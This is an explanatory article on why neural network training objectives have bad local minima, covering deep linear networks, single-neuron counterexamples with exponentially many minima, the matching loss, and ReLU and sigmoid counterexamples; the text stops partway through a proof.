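# Why bad local minima are hard to remove from non-convex training objectives: negative results and counterexamples

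## What is a bad local minimum, and why was it hoped that neural networks have none?

A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters, called weights. It passes an input through layers of simple units called neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the result. Training adjusts the weights to make the network's outputs match a set of examples. In practice, it does this by going downhill on a function that measures the mismatch. That function is not convex (roughly, it isn't shaped like a single bowl), so a downhill search could stop at a point that is lower than everything near it but far worse than the best point available. Such a point is called a bad local minimum. Theorists have asked since the 1980s whether neural networks have bad local minima, and much of the answer consists of counterexamples in settings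 where people had hoped there were none.

### Minima, saddle points and valleys

Take n examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ, and write f_θ(x) for the output of the network with parameters θ. The training objective is the average loss

F(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ)),

where ℓ measures the error on one example. Most of the theory uses the squared loss, (y − f_θ(x))². Gradient descent starts from some θ and repeatedly replaces it by θ − η∇F(θ), where ∇F is the vector of slopes and η a small step size. It comes to a halt only at critical points, where ∇F = 0.

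A global minimum is a point where F takes its lowest value. A local minimum is a point where F is no higher than at any other point in some neighbourhood, and it is bad (also called "spurious" or "suboptimal") if it is not also global. For example, the one-parameter curve q(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w has two dips, one near w = −1.04 with height about −0.31 and one near w = 0.96 with height about 0.29, separated by a hump near w = 0.08. The right-hand dip is a bad local minimum, and gradient descent with small steps ends there whenever it starts to the right of the hump.

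Neural networks can produce a less obvious kind. Let the network be a single neuron with the activation ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and let the only example be x = 1, y = 1. The objective is

F(w) = (1 − ReLU(w))².

For positive w, F(w) = (1 − w)², which reaches zero at w = 1. For negative w, the neuron outputs 0, so F(w) = 1. No point near a negative w is lower, so every negative w is a local minimum, and a bad one because F is zero elsewhere. The slope there is zero, so gradient descent from a negative start never moves. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, use this example to argue that the interesting question is whether bad minima remain under conditions that ought to remove them, since people have known for decades that some networks have bad minima.

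Every path from the bad dip of q to the global minimum climbs over the hump. In the ReLU example, a path from w = −1 can follow the flat stretch right to 0 and then descend to 1 without ever going uphill. A bad valley is a region from which no continuous path reaches the global minimum value without climbing. So q has a bad valley and the ReLU objective has none, though both have bad local minima. *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (2018) reserves the phrase "truly bad" for local minima with barriers all round them. That seems fair as a description of the objective's shape, but a path that starts out flat doesn't help an algorithm that follows the slope.

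A loss may also have no lowest point, only a minimum at infinity. For example, if the activation is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the loss (1 − sigmoid(w))² falls towards 0 as w grows but never reaches it.

A saddle point is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. A saddle is strict if the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) has a negative eigenvalue, meaning that the curvature is negative in some direction. It is degenerate if a descent direction can be detected only from higher derivatives. Strict saddles are fairly harmless because many standard first-order methods escape them. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (Wang, Díaz and Jiang, 2026) therefore calls a landscape benign when every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a strict saddle. On such a landscape, a method that avoids strict saddles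 must reach a global minimum if it converges. Other authors require only that there be no bad local minima, and "benign" has that weaker meaning here unless the strict-saddle condition is also stated. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) uses "partially benign" for landscapes that meet one of the two conditions.

*The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) splits the error that remains after training into two gaps. The first is between the point the algorithm has reached and the point it would reach with unlimited time, and the second is between that point and the global minimum. More computing closes only the first gap. In a benign landscape, where every local minimum is global, the second gap vanishes if the algorithm converges to a local minimum.

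### Data that ought to make things easy

Realizability is one of three conditions that recur in the theorems. Data are realizable if some setting of the network's parameters fits them exactly. With squared loss, the global minimum is then zero, so any local minimum with positive loss is bad.

A network is overparameterised if it has more parameters or neurons than it needs to fit the data or the target. Theorists often take this to mean that a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) has at least as many neurons as there are training examples.

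In the teacher-student setting, a fixed network, the teacher, generates the labels, and training adjusts another network, the student, to match it. If the student has the same form as the teacher and is at least as large, the data are realizable by construction. A common version uses Gaussian inputs and ReLU neurons, with weight vectors vᵢ in the teacher and wᵢ in the student, and its objective is the expected value of (Σᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x) − Σᵢ ReLU(vᵢ·x))². Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) point out in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks* that this setting is appealing because the expectation has a closed form, but they object that real inputs are not Gaussian and real labels do not come from a neural network.

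That last objective is a population objective, meaning that it averages over a whole distribution of inputs. Training minimises the empirical objective, which averages over a finite sample and can have bad local minima even when the population objective is benign. Wang and colleagues prove that, for one such signal-recovery problem, the empirical objective has a bad local minimum with a probability that stays above 13 per cent as the sample grows without limit.

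### Deep linear networks

In the late 1980s, the evidence that local minima did little harm was experimental. Sun and colleagues recall that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, in the expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, complained that researchers spoke as though getting trapped were rarely a serious problem, and conjectured that the problem would get worse as the number of inputs grew. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) noted that many simulations had persuaded people that local minima were mostly harmless, but no analytical result supported this view. They tried to prove one for the simplest case, the linear network.

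A linear network has no activation function. Its output is W_L⋯W₂W₁x, a product of weight matrices applied to the input, so it computes nothing that a single matrix could not. As a function of the separate matrices, though, the objective is non-convex, and gradient descent works on the separate matrices. The smallest instance has two weights and one example:

F(v, w) = (1 − vw)².

The partial derivatives of F(v, w) = (1 − vw)² are −2w(1 − vw) and −2v(1 − vw). Both are zero only when vw = 1 or v = w = 0. Every point on the curve vw = 1 is a global minimum, because F is zero there and never negative. At the origin, F = 1. A small step to (ε, ε) lowers F to (1 − ε²)², while a step to (ε, −ε) raises it to (1 + ε²)², so the origin is a saddle. It is a strict saddle because the Hessian there has a negative eigenvalue (the eigenvalues are 2 and −2). F has no other critical points, so it has no bad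 local minima.

The example also shows that a loss can have disconnected sets of global minima without having a bad local minimum. The curve vw = 1 has two separate branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative, and the loss must rise along any path between them. As Ding and colleagues observe, the only critical point between the branches is a saddle.

Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network*, work out where gradient descent leads on this surface. In the limit of very small steps, v² − w² stays constant, so each trajectory follows a fixed hyperbola. Therefore, only starting points on the line v = −w lead to the origin. A random starting point is off that line with probability one, and descent from it ends at a global minimum.

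Baldi and Hornik proved the analogous statement for one hidden linear layer of any width p no larger than the number n of inputs and outputs. Under mild conditions on the data, the best single matrix for the task has n natural directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much capturing it reduces the squared error. A network with p hidden units can capture at most p of them. At each full-rank critical point, the network captures some set of p directions perfectly and none of the others. The set with the p largest eigenvalues gives the global minimum, and every other set gives saddles. With n = 10 and p = 3 there are 120 sets, so there is one global minimum (up to rescalings that leave the overall map unchanged) and 119 families of full-rank saddles. There are also saddles of lower rank.

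The network cannot get stuck with a poor set of directions, because rotating one of them can always lower the error. If the network has captured a direction with eigenvalue λ and missed one with a larger eigenvalue μ, a calculation by Lejay and colleagues shows that rotating the captured direction towards the missed one through an angle φ lowers the squared error by (μ − λ) sin²φ. This reduction grows steadily from the start of the rotation up to a right angle.

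Baldi and Hornik asserted the result for more than one hidden layer without proof. In *Linear Learning*, Baldi sketched an argument that reduces the deep network to the solved case of one hidden layer by grouping the matrices on either side of the narrowest layer. Kawaguchi (2016) gave a full proof for squared loss, with any depth and any layer widths, in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*. His theorem assumes that the output dimension is no larger than the input dimension, that the data matrices have full rank, and that the eigenvalues are distinct. Under these assumptions, every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle.

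Depth does change the saddles, which are all strict with one hidden layer but include degenerate ones with two or more. The function (1 − uvw)² has a degenerate saddle at the origin. It is approximately 1 − 2uvw nearby, so all its second derivatives vanish at the origin and the descent appears only at third order.

Later work simplified and broadened the theorem, and the question is now largely settled for linear networks. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) shows that each local minimum of the deep linear model corresponds to a local minimum of the shallow model. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result from the squared loss to any convex differentiable loss, provided no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, and finds that the result can fail if the loss is not differentiable. For the squared loss, Lejay and colleagues assume only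 that the input matrix has full column rank.

### The conjecture for nonlinear networks

Linear networks have little practical use, but the theorems about them mattered because they suggested that the non-convexity from stacking layers was harmless, and that the good behaviour of real networks might have the same explanation. Sun and colleagues state the simplest form of the resulting hypothesis, that every local minimum is a global minimum. Ding and colleagues initially believed a more careful version, which restricts the claim to overparameterised networks, generic data (all data outside a set of measure zero) and a large class of activations that includes every smooth, strictly increasing one.

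Kawaguchi gave this hope some direct support by extending his theorem to ReLU networks, but the extension uses an assumption from *Open Problem* (Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous, 2015). That paper had linked network objectives to the energy of spin glasses, a model from statistical physics. The assumption is that each path through the network switches on or off at random, independently of the input and the weights. Kawaguchi grants that this independence is unrealistic. Averaging over the switches also turns the ReLU network into a linear one, so the result is weak evidence about nonlinear networks.

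Ding and colleagues had better evidence on a much smaller scale. For one example and one neuron, they proved that (1 − vσ(w))² has no bad local minima unless the activation σ takes the value zero at one of its own local minima or maxima. This exception includes ReLU but no strictly increasing activation. They extended the proof to two examples, but it failed for three, and trying to repair it led them to counterexamples.

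The argument for linear networks assumes that, except at saddles, small changes to the weights can move the network's output in whatever direction lowers the loss. This assumption fails for (1 − ReLU(w))². The loss is still convex in the output, but when w is negative, small changes to w don't change the output. Yun and colleagues conclude that the absence of bad minima is in general a property of linear networks only, and that even the slightest nonlinearity in the activation can destroy it.

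### Existence, number and hardness

Negative results about training objectives come in three strengths, which are often confused. An existence result gives an example of a bad local minimum. A counting result shows that there are many, typically exponentially many in the number of parameters. A hardness result rules out any efficient algorithm for finding the global minimum, including algorithms that don't follow the gradient.

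Hardness is defined using terms from complexity theory. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a network has weights with at most a given loss on given data resembles an NP problem, since suitable weights, if short enough to write down, would be a certificate. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast translation of every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B would also give a fast algorithm for A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which few researchers expect.

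A count of bad minima presupposes that some exist, but otherwise none of the three claims implies another. The curve q has exactly one bad minimum, so the existence of bad minima does not imply that there are many. Add up d copies of q, each with its own parameter, to get q(w₁) + … + q(w_d). Every combination of dips is a local minimum, so there are 2ᵈ local minima, all but one of them bad. For d = 100 that is more than 10³⁰. The problem is still trivial, because one can minimise each term separately. Exponentially many bad minima therefore do not make a problem hard, even though naive descent from a random start will fail.

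Training can be hard even when the objective has no bad local minima. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) study a nonlinear generalisation of deep linear networks that can represent functions which gradient descent provably cannot learn in polynomially many steps. They prove that its population objective has no bad valleys for any realizable target, and that every local minimum of minimum norm is global. They prove hardness only for gradient descent, not for all algorithms, so the result does not establish NP-hardness.

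The claims also differ in scope. An existence or counting theorem can concern one objective with one dataset, whereas NP-hardness concerns an infinite family of problems. A single fixed objective cannot be NP-hard, because a program could have the answer built in. As Ding and colleagues remark, only some instances in a hard family need to be hard, and the datasets that people train on may not be among them.

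## How can a single neuron have exponentially many local minima?

A single neuron with d inputs computes φ(w·x), where w is a vector of d weights and φ is the activation. Even a network this simple can have bad local minima. In *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, Sontag and Sussmann (1989) showed this with 125 training examples for a neuron with four weights and a threshold, where every input and desired output is 1 or −1. The paper describes the opposite view, which many people held in the 1980s, as "folk knowledge" based on the rough argument that training without hidden neurons looks like ordinary least squares, which is convex.

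The analogy with least squares fails because the activation is nonlinear. For a linear neuron, the squared error on each example is a convex function of the weights, so the sum of these errors is convex too. For a sigmoid neuron, the separate errors are not convex, and their minima can lie far apart. The difficulty is keeping a minimum of one error from disappearing when the others are added. Sontag and Sussmann did this by repeating one input many times. The error on that input is almost constant around the minimum they wanted to keep but much lower elsewhere, so the minimum remains but is no longer the global one.

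*Back propagation fails to separate where perceptrons succeed* (Brady, Raghavan and Slawny, 1989) gives examples of linearly separable data, meaning data whose two classes a flat boundary can divide, on which backpropagation fails but the older perceptron algorithm succeeds. Backpropagation is the standard method of computing the gradient, and at the time the name also referred to training with that gradient. One example has only four two-dimensional inputs, and descent reaches its bad minima from a large set of starting points. In another, descent finds the objective's only minimum, but that minimum misclassifies some of the data, so the fault lies with the objective.

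Sontag and Sussmann (1991) proved in *Back propagation separates where perceptrons do* that changing the loss removes bad local minima when the data are separable. The new loss does not penalize overshoot in the right direction. In the version Sontag described to a newsgroup in *BP, local minima, perceptrons* (1989), an output above 0.75 incurs no loss when the desired output is 1. Descent then finds separating weights in finite time, but bad minima can still occur if the data are not separable.

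### One minimum per example

None of this work counted the minima. In 1995, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* that the number of minima can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Their construction starts with one weight.

Take the logistic activation σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and squared loss, and let the first example be x = 1 with y = σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Its loss, (σ(w) − 0.73)², is zero at w = 1. As w grows, σ(w) approaches 1, so the loss levels off at about 0.072.

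We now add a second example with x = 100 and the same y. Its loss is the same curve squeezed horizontally by a factor of 100, so it is zero at w = 0.01 and nearly flat by w = 0.1. Around w = 1 it adds a nearly constant amount, which leaves the first example's dip intact. Around w = 0.01, the first example's loss stays close to 0.05 because w changes so little. The sum therefore has a dip of height about 0.052 near w = 0.01 and a bad local minimum of height about 0.072 near w = 1, with a hump of height about 0.118 between them.

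A third example with x = 10,000 adds a dip near w = 0.0001, and so on. Each new dip lies in the short interval next to zero where the earlier losses barely vary, and the new example's loss is flat wherever the earlier dips are, so n examples give n local minima.

The proof for general activations uses *minimum-containing sets* to show that local minima exist without locating them exactly. A bounded open set U is minimum-containing for a continuous function f if, for every point on the boundary of U, some point inside U has a lower value of f. The function f must have a lowest point on U together with its boundary. That point cannot be on the boundary, so U contains a local minimum, and disjoint sets of this kind contain different minima. In one dimension, U can be any bounded open interval containing a point where f is lower than at both ends.

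Choose positive numbers w⁻ < w\* < w⁺ at which φ takes three different values, and set y = φ(w\*). An example with input x₀ and target y has zero loss at w\*/x₀ and positive loss at w⁻/x₀ and w⁺/x₀. Let x₀ grow, and two things happen:

- All three points approach zero, so the earlier examples contribute almost the same amount at each of them. The interval from w⁻/x₀ to w⁺/x₀ becomes minimum-containing for the total.
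- On the earlier intervals, the new example's loss approaches a single limit, L(y, φ(∞)). It adds nearly the same amount at the ends as at the low point, so those intervals remain minimum-containing.

The inequalities are strict, so some finite x₀ is large enough, and induction gives n minima. (If the loss has no limit, it goes up and down forever and one example already supplies infinitely many minima.)

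The argument requires only that the activation is not constant, that the loss is zero for a perfect match and positive otherwise, and that L(y, φ(z)) is continuous and bounded. Squared loss meets these conditions with the logistic function or tanh, but not with ReLU, where it is unbounded.

The proof may require enormous inputs, but moderate ones can be enough to produce a bad local minimum. Auer and colleagues plot the error for two examples, x = 10 with y = 0.55 and x = 0.7 with y = 0.25. The total squared error has a global minimum of about 0.064 near w = 0.01 and a bad local minimum of about 0.30 near w = −1.57.

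### Multiplying the minima

With d inputs, give each example a single non-zero input. An example whose only non-zero input is the third one depends only on w₃, so the objective splits into a sum f(w₁) + … + f(w_d), just as it did for the d copies of the two-dip curve q. Here f is the one-weight objective for ⌊n/d⌋ examples, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and it has at least that many minima. Every combination of them is a local minimum of the whole, which gives at least

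⌊n/d⌋ᵈ

distinct local minima. The formal version replaces dips with boxes whose sides are minimum-containing intervals. A point on the boundary of such a box has at least one coordinate at an end of its interval, and moving each such coordinate to a low point inside lowers the sum.

Many neurons also have a bias b, an extra weight added to w·x before the activation. This prevents the separation, because the bias affects the loss on every example. Auer and colleagues still obtain ⌊n/2d⌋ᵈ minima, provided that the activation and the loss are symmetric about a central point, as the logistic function and squared loss are. The factor of 2 would be expected if each example were paired with a mirror image to keep the bias fixed.

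| Examples n | Inputs d | Minima without bias (at least) | Minima with bias (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5² = 25 | 2² = 4 |
| 20 | 10 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10¹⁰ | 5¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 5¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁶⁹ |

The bound grows exponentially in d when the number of examples per input is fixed. For fixed d, it grows only polynomially in n, and it is trivial when there are fewer than two examples per input.

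Local minima can be numerous without being poor. With y = σ(1) and widely separated scales, fitting one example on an axis leaves each of the others with a loss between about 0.053 and 0.072, so the loss at the highest of the 10¹⁰ minima is only about 35 per cent above the loss at the lowest.

Data like these are contrived, and Auer and colleagues left open whether the number of minima grows exponentially for any natural data. Later work has made progress on random inputs using the Kac–Rice formula, which gives the expected number of critical points of a random function (points where its gradient is zero). Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli (2019), in *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*, derived the average number of critical points for a family of models that includes single neurons. They treat the typical number separately, because rare datasets with very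 many critical points can dominate the average. Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2025), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, bounded the expected number of local minima for Gaussian inputs, in a setting that also covers two-layer networks.

*Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization* (Montanari and Saeed, 2026) gives the most direct answer for one neuron. It derives a formula for the exponential growth rate of the expected number of minima when n and d grow in proportion, the inputs are Gaussian, and the loss depends on w·x and may be non-convex. It also gives conditions under which this rate is zero, and Montanari and Saeed expect the minimiser to be unique in those cases. So a non-convex loss on a single neuron does not by itself produce exponentially many minima. But Gaussian inputs aren't natural data either, so this only partly answers the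 1995 question.

### Where a random start leads

For one ReLU neuron, a simple construction lets us calculate how often descent from random weights would end in a bad minimum. For a small ε > 0, each axis has two examples, one with x = 1/2 and y = √(2ε), the other with x = −1 and y = 1. The neuron responds only to the first example if its weight on that axis is positive, and only to the second if the weight is negative. The average loss on one axis has a local minimum of ε at w = −1 and another of 1/2 at w = 2√(2ε). With d axes there are 2ᵈ local minima, and the best has an average loss of ε.

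Suppose each starting weight is independently positive or negative with probability 1/2, as in the usual symmetric initialisations. On each side of zero, descent moves a weight towards the minimum on that side, so with small steps no weight changes sign. About half the weights end in the bad minimum, and the final loss is close to 1/4 when it could have been ε. The loss ends at 1/8 or lower only if at most about a quarter of the weights start on the wrong side. This has probability at most e^(−d/16), which is less than 10⁻²⁷ for d = 1,000.

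The exponentially many bad minima of a single neuron need not be an obstacle for a wider network trained on the same data. Consider a hidden layer of H ReLU neurons, each with its own random output weight. A neuron is useful for a given example if it responds to the input (probability 1/2) and its output weight has the right sign (also 1/2). The probability that no neuron is useful for that example is (3/4)ᴴ, so the probability that any of the 2d examples lacks a useful neuron is at most 2d(3/4)ᴴ. For d = 100 and H = 40, this bound is about 0.2 per cent. If every example has a useful neuron, the region in which training starts, where each neuron keeps its initial pattern of responses and output sign, contains a point as good as any the network can reach. Descent might still leave that region or fail to find its lowest point, and the calculation relies on each example having only one non-zero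 input.

### Exact fits and the matching loss

In all these constructions, no single weight vector fits every example. Auer and colleagues prove that bad local minima require this inconsistency. Suppose instead that some w₀ fits every example exactly, that φ is increasing, and that the loss grows as the output moves away from the target. Along any straight line away from w₀, each example's w·x either stays constant or moves steadily away from its correct value, so neither the loss on that example nor the total loss can fall. It follows that the loss never rises along the straight line from any point to w₀, and the exact solutions form one connected surface.

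If an exact fit exists and φ is strictly increasing, there are no bad local minima. They can remain if φ has flat stretches. For example, (1 − ReLU(w))² has an exact fit at w = 1 but also has bad local minima at negative w.

This way of ruling out bad local minima requires an exact fit. When the inputs are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d, an exact fit always exists for targets in the range of a strictly increasing φ, because one can solve w·xᵢ = φ⁻¹(yᵢ) for all the examples at once. With more examples than weights, an exact fit is impossible for almost any set of targets. A near fit is not enough, since the ReLU construction has 2ᵈ minima however small ε is. Linear separability, which requires only that each output fall on the correct side of a boundary, isn't enough either, as the separable four-input example of Brady and colleagues shows.

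The other escape keeps the data and changes the loss. For a differentiable, increasing φ, Auer and colleagues define the *matching loss* between a target y and an output ŷ as

L_φ(y, ŷ) = ∫ (φ(z) − y) dz, from z = φ⁻¹(y) to z = φ⁻¹(ŷ).

This loss is the area between the activation curve and a horizontal line at height y. For the identity activation it is half the squared error, and for the logistic function it is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Since ŷ = φ(w·x), the gradient of the loss with respect to w is (φ(w·x) − y)x. Its curvature in any direction v is φ′(w·x)(v·x)², which is never negative. The objective is therefore convex, and all its local minima are global, whether or not the data are realizable.

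The gradient of squared loss has a factor of φ′(w·x) that the gradient of cross-entropy lacks, and this factor makes squared loss go flat. For example, a logistic neuron with a target of 0 and w·x = 10 outputs 0.99995, so its error is nearly as large as possible. Yet the slope of the squared loss with respect to w·x is only about 0.00009, while the slope of cross-entropy is close to 1. In the two-example construction, cross-entropy removes the dip at w = 1 because the example with x = 100 contributes a slope of about 27 there, compared with almost nothing under squared loss.

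Switching to the matching loss changes the function being minimised, so the weights with the lowest cross-entropy may not have the lowest squared error. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one badly mislabelled example can pull the weights a long way, whereas the squared loss of a logistic neuron never exceeds 1 per example.

### Hidden layers and interchangeable neurons

Both ways of avoiding bad local minima depend on w·x being linear in the weights. With a hidden layer, the output neuron instead receives Σₖ vₖφ(wₖ·x), which is not linear in the weights. Squared loss is the matching loss for a linear output, up to a factor of two, but even (1 − vw)² has a saddle, so it is not convex. The argument from an exact fit also fails, because the sum over hidden neurons can move back towards its correct value along a straight line away from the solution, and the loss can then fall again.

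Gori and Tesi (1992), in *On the problem of local minima in backpropagation*, showed that descent can get stuck in a network with hidden neurons. In their example, some weights achieve zero loss, so descent can get stuck even on realizable data. They also proved convergence for linearly separable classes, under conditions on the network and the training set-up. Brady and colleagues had found multilayer networks that fail on separable data, so those networks must violate at least one of these conditions.

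No choice of loss makes the training objective of a network with a hidden layer convex in general, because the hidden neurons are interchangeable. Swapping all the weights into and out of two hidden neurons doesn't change the function the network computes, so if the original weights were a global minimum, the swapped ones are too. Convexity would require the point halfway between these two sets of weights to be just as good. At that point the two neurons are identical, so the network is in effect one neuron smaller and will usually fit the data less well.

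Swapping neurons within a layer also multiplies minima. A layer of H neurons has H! orderings, and with tanh activations, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of any neuron also leaves the network's output unchanged. Reed and Marks (1999) count 2ᴴH! equivalent weight vectors in *Neural Smithing*, or about 3.7 billion for H = 10. These copies are harmless because they all have the same loss, so it doesn't matter which one gradient descent finds.

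The minima that Auer and colleagues constructed are not copies of this kind, because a lone neuron has no other neuron to swap with and different minima give different functions. In the two-example case, the neuron at w = 0.01 outputs about 0.50 for x = 1 and 0.73 for x = 100. At w = 1, it outputs about 0.73 and 1.00.

For a network with hidden layers, a count of minima means little until the copies are divided out. Reed and Marks note that in a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons, swapping neurons and reversing signs are the only weight changes that preserve the function, so any further minima compute something different. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), adding one neuron per layer to a tanh network of minimal size joins the copies into a single connected set. Experiments also suggest that swaps account for much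 of the apparent separation between independently trained networks. In work reviewed in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), researchers reordered the neurons of one such network to match another, and the loss then hardly rose along the straight line between their weights.

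## Do ordinary activation functions create bad local minima?

Auer and colleagues needed carefully spaced inputs to give a single neuron many bad minima, but a network with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons has bad minima on almost any dataset. The graph of ReLU, like those of many common activations, is a straight line over part of its input range. If every neuron operates on such a stretch for every training example, the network computes an affine function (a linear function plus a constant), and still does after any small change to the weights. The best affine fit to the data is then a local minimum, and a bad one if the network could fit the data better by using the bends in its activations.

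### Three points and two neurons

Take the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a network with two ReLU neurons:

f(x) = v₁ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + v₂ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + a.

Set w₁ = w₂ = 1, b₁ = b₂ = 2, v₁ = 1, v₂ = −1 and a = 2/3. Each neuron receives 1, 2 and 3 on the three examples, so both are active throughout, and they stay active as long as no w or b changes by 1/2 or more. Until then the network computes the straight line

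f(x) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂)x + (v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + a).

The best straight-line fit to these points is flat at height 2/3, with a summed squared error of 2/3. The network computes this line, so these weights are a local minimum. But two ReLU neurons can fit the points exactly, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

A path leads out of this minimum without ever going uphill. First, v₁ and v₂ shrink to zero together, which leaves the output at 2/3 because the two neurons cancel. The hidden weights then have no effect, so w₂ can move to −1 and both hidden biases to 0. Finally, v₁ and v₂ rise to 1 while a falls to 0, and the error falls steadily from 2/3 to zero. The minimum is therefore not in a bad valley. Gradient descent doesn't find this path, though. Close enough to the minimum, the loss is that of a linear model, so gradient descent started there settles back on the flat line.

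### Almost every dataset

Yun and colleagues proved that bad local minima exist for nearly all data. Their theorem concerns squared loss and a network with one output and one hidden layer of at least two neurons. The activation has a slope s₊ > 0 for positive inputs and a different slope s₋ ≥ 0 for negative ones, which covers ReLU and leaky ReLU. If the inputs are distinct and no affine function fits the labels exactly, the objective has infinitely many bad local minima, all with the same loss as the least-squares affine fit. There are infinitely many because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number, leaves the network's output unchanged. The theorem holds no matter how wide the hidden layer is, and even if the two slopes are as close as 1 and 1.0001.

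The harder half of the proof is to show that the network can always beat the line. Suppose the labels at −1, 0 and 1 are 0, 0 and 1. The least-squares line predicts −1/6, 1/3 and 5/6, with a summed squared error of 1/6. Choose a cut β between two of the predictions, say β = 1/12, and let two ReLU neurons compute

β + ReLU(ŷ − β + γ) − ReLU(−ŷ + β + γ),

where ŷ is the line's prediction and γ is a small number. This equals ŷ + γ when ŷ is well above the cut and ŷ − γ when it is well below, so it shifts the predictions on the two sides in opposite directions. Unless the line's errors on each side add up to zero, one sign of γ must reduce the loss. Here γ = −1/9 brings it down from 0.167 to 0.130. Yun and colleagues need a separate argument when the errors cancel at every cut, or when the line is flat and there is nowhere to cut, as with the V-shaped data above.

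He, Wang and Tao (2020), in *Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks*, extend the result to networks of any depth with several outputs, most differentiable losses, and any piecewise linear activation except a single straight line. They assume that the inputs are distinct, that no linear model fits the data, and that the hidden layers are wider than the output layer. For activations such as |z|, whose slopes on either side of the bend sum to zero, the result requires slightly wider layers.

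He and colleagues divide the parameter space into finitely many cells, within which each neuron stays on the same linear piece of its activation function for each example. For one hidden layer, a two-piece activation and a convex loss, all the local minima inside a cell have the same loss, which is the lowest in that cell, and a path of constant loss connects them. So even if there are infinitely many local minima inside the cells, they have only finitely many different loss values.

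### Activations with no straight stretch

The sigmoid and tanh have no straight segment, so networks that use them cannot reproduce a linear model exactly. Yun and colleagues give a separate counterexample for these functions, with two inputs, two hidden neurons and three training examples. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have label 0, and the point midway between them, (½, ½), has label 1. The network can fit these data exactly, yet it has a local minimum where it outputs 1/3 on all three examples, the same output as the best linear model.

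Their general proof uses Taylor expansions, but a shorter argument works for the sigmoid. Give both hidden neurons input weights (−1, −1), no bias, and an output weight of about 0.62. Each neuron then receives −1 on every example, and the network outputs 1/3. After any small change to the weights, the neurons still receive negative inputs, where the sigmoid curves upwards, and the output weights are still positive. The output at the midpoint therefore can't exceed the average of the outputs at the two ends. The labels peak at the midpoint, and 1/3 everywhere is the best fit without a peak there, so no small change to the weights can reduce the loss.

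So bad local minima can exist even when the activation function has no linear pieces. But this example uses a single dataset, whereas the theorem for ReLU-like activations covers almost all datasets. Ding and colleagues later studied smooth activations in wide networks.

### Any depth and any target that is not affine

Christof and Kowalczyk (2022) give the most general version of the imitation argument in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima in Certain Neural Network Training Problems*. They consider networks of any depth with one output and continuous, non-polynomial activations. The target can be a finite list of labels or a continuous function on a bounded region, so the results apply to population objectives as well as empirical ones. The loss must be differentiable, with a derivative that is zero only when the network's output matches the target, and a best affine (or constant)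 fit must exist. They prove one theorem for activations that are affine with nonzero slope on some interval and another for activations that are constant on some interval. In the table, m is the number of parameters and d is the number of inputs.

| | Sloping stretch in every layer (Theorem 3.1) | Flat stretch in at least one layer (Theorem 3.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Width of hidden layers | At least 2 | Any |
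| Target | Any that is not affine | Any that is not constant |
| Loss at the bad minima | That of the best affine fit | That of the best constant fit |
| Dimension of the set of bad minima | At least m − d − 1 | At least m − 1 |

ReLU satisfies both conditions, and leaky ReLU satisfies only the first. Among continuous activations with a straight segment, the theorems exclude only those that are straight everywhere, and Kawaguchi's theorem on linear networks shows why this exclusion is necessary.

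The dimensions come from counting equations. An affine function of d inputs has d + 1 coefficients, so matching the best affine fit imposes d + 1 conditions on the m parameters and leaves m − d − 1 dimensions free. The two-neuron network above has seven parameters and one input, so its bad minima include a five-dimensional set. If both neurons are off for every example, only the output bias affects the loss. It must equal 2/3, and the other six parameters can vary as long as the neurons stay off.

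As with the earlier theorems, it is easy to show that these points are local minima and harder to show that they are not global. Authors had usually done this by constructing better weights by hand, which becomes unmanageable for deep networks and general activations. Christof and Kowalczyk use the universal approximation theorem instead. It states that sums of enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. A network of fixed size can't do that, but the theorem still helps:

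1. Suppose that the best affine fit z were a global minimum. One neuron in each layer is enough to compute z. Since every layer has at least two neurons, the others can form a second network, with output g, and the whole network can compute z + sg for any number s.
2. No choice of g and s can then lower the loss, so the derivative of the loss at z must be zero in the direction of every such g.
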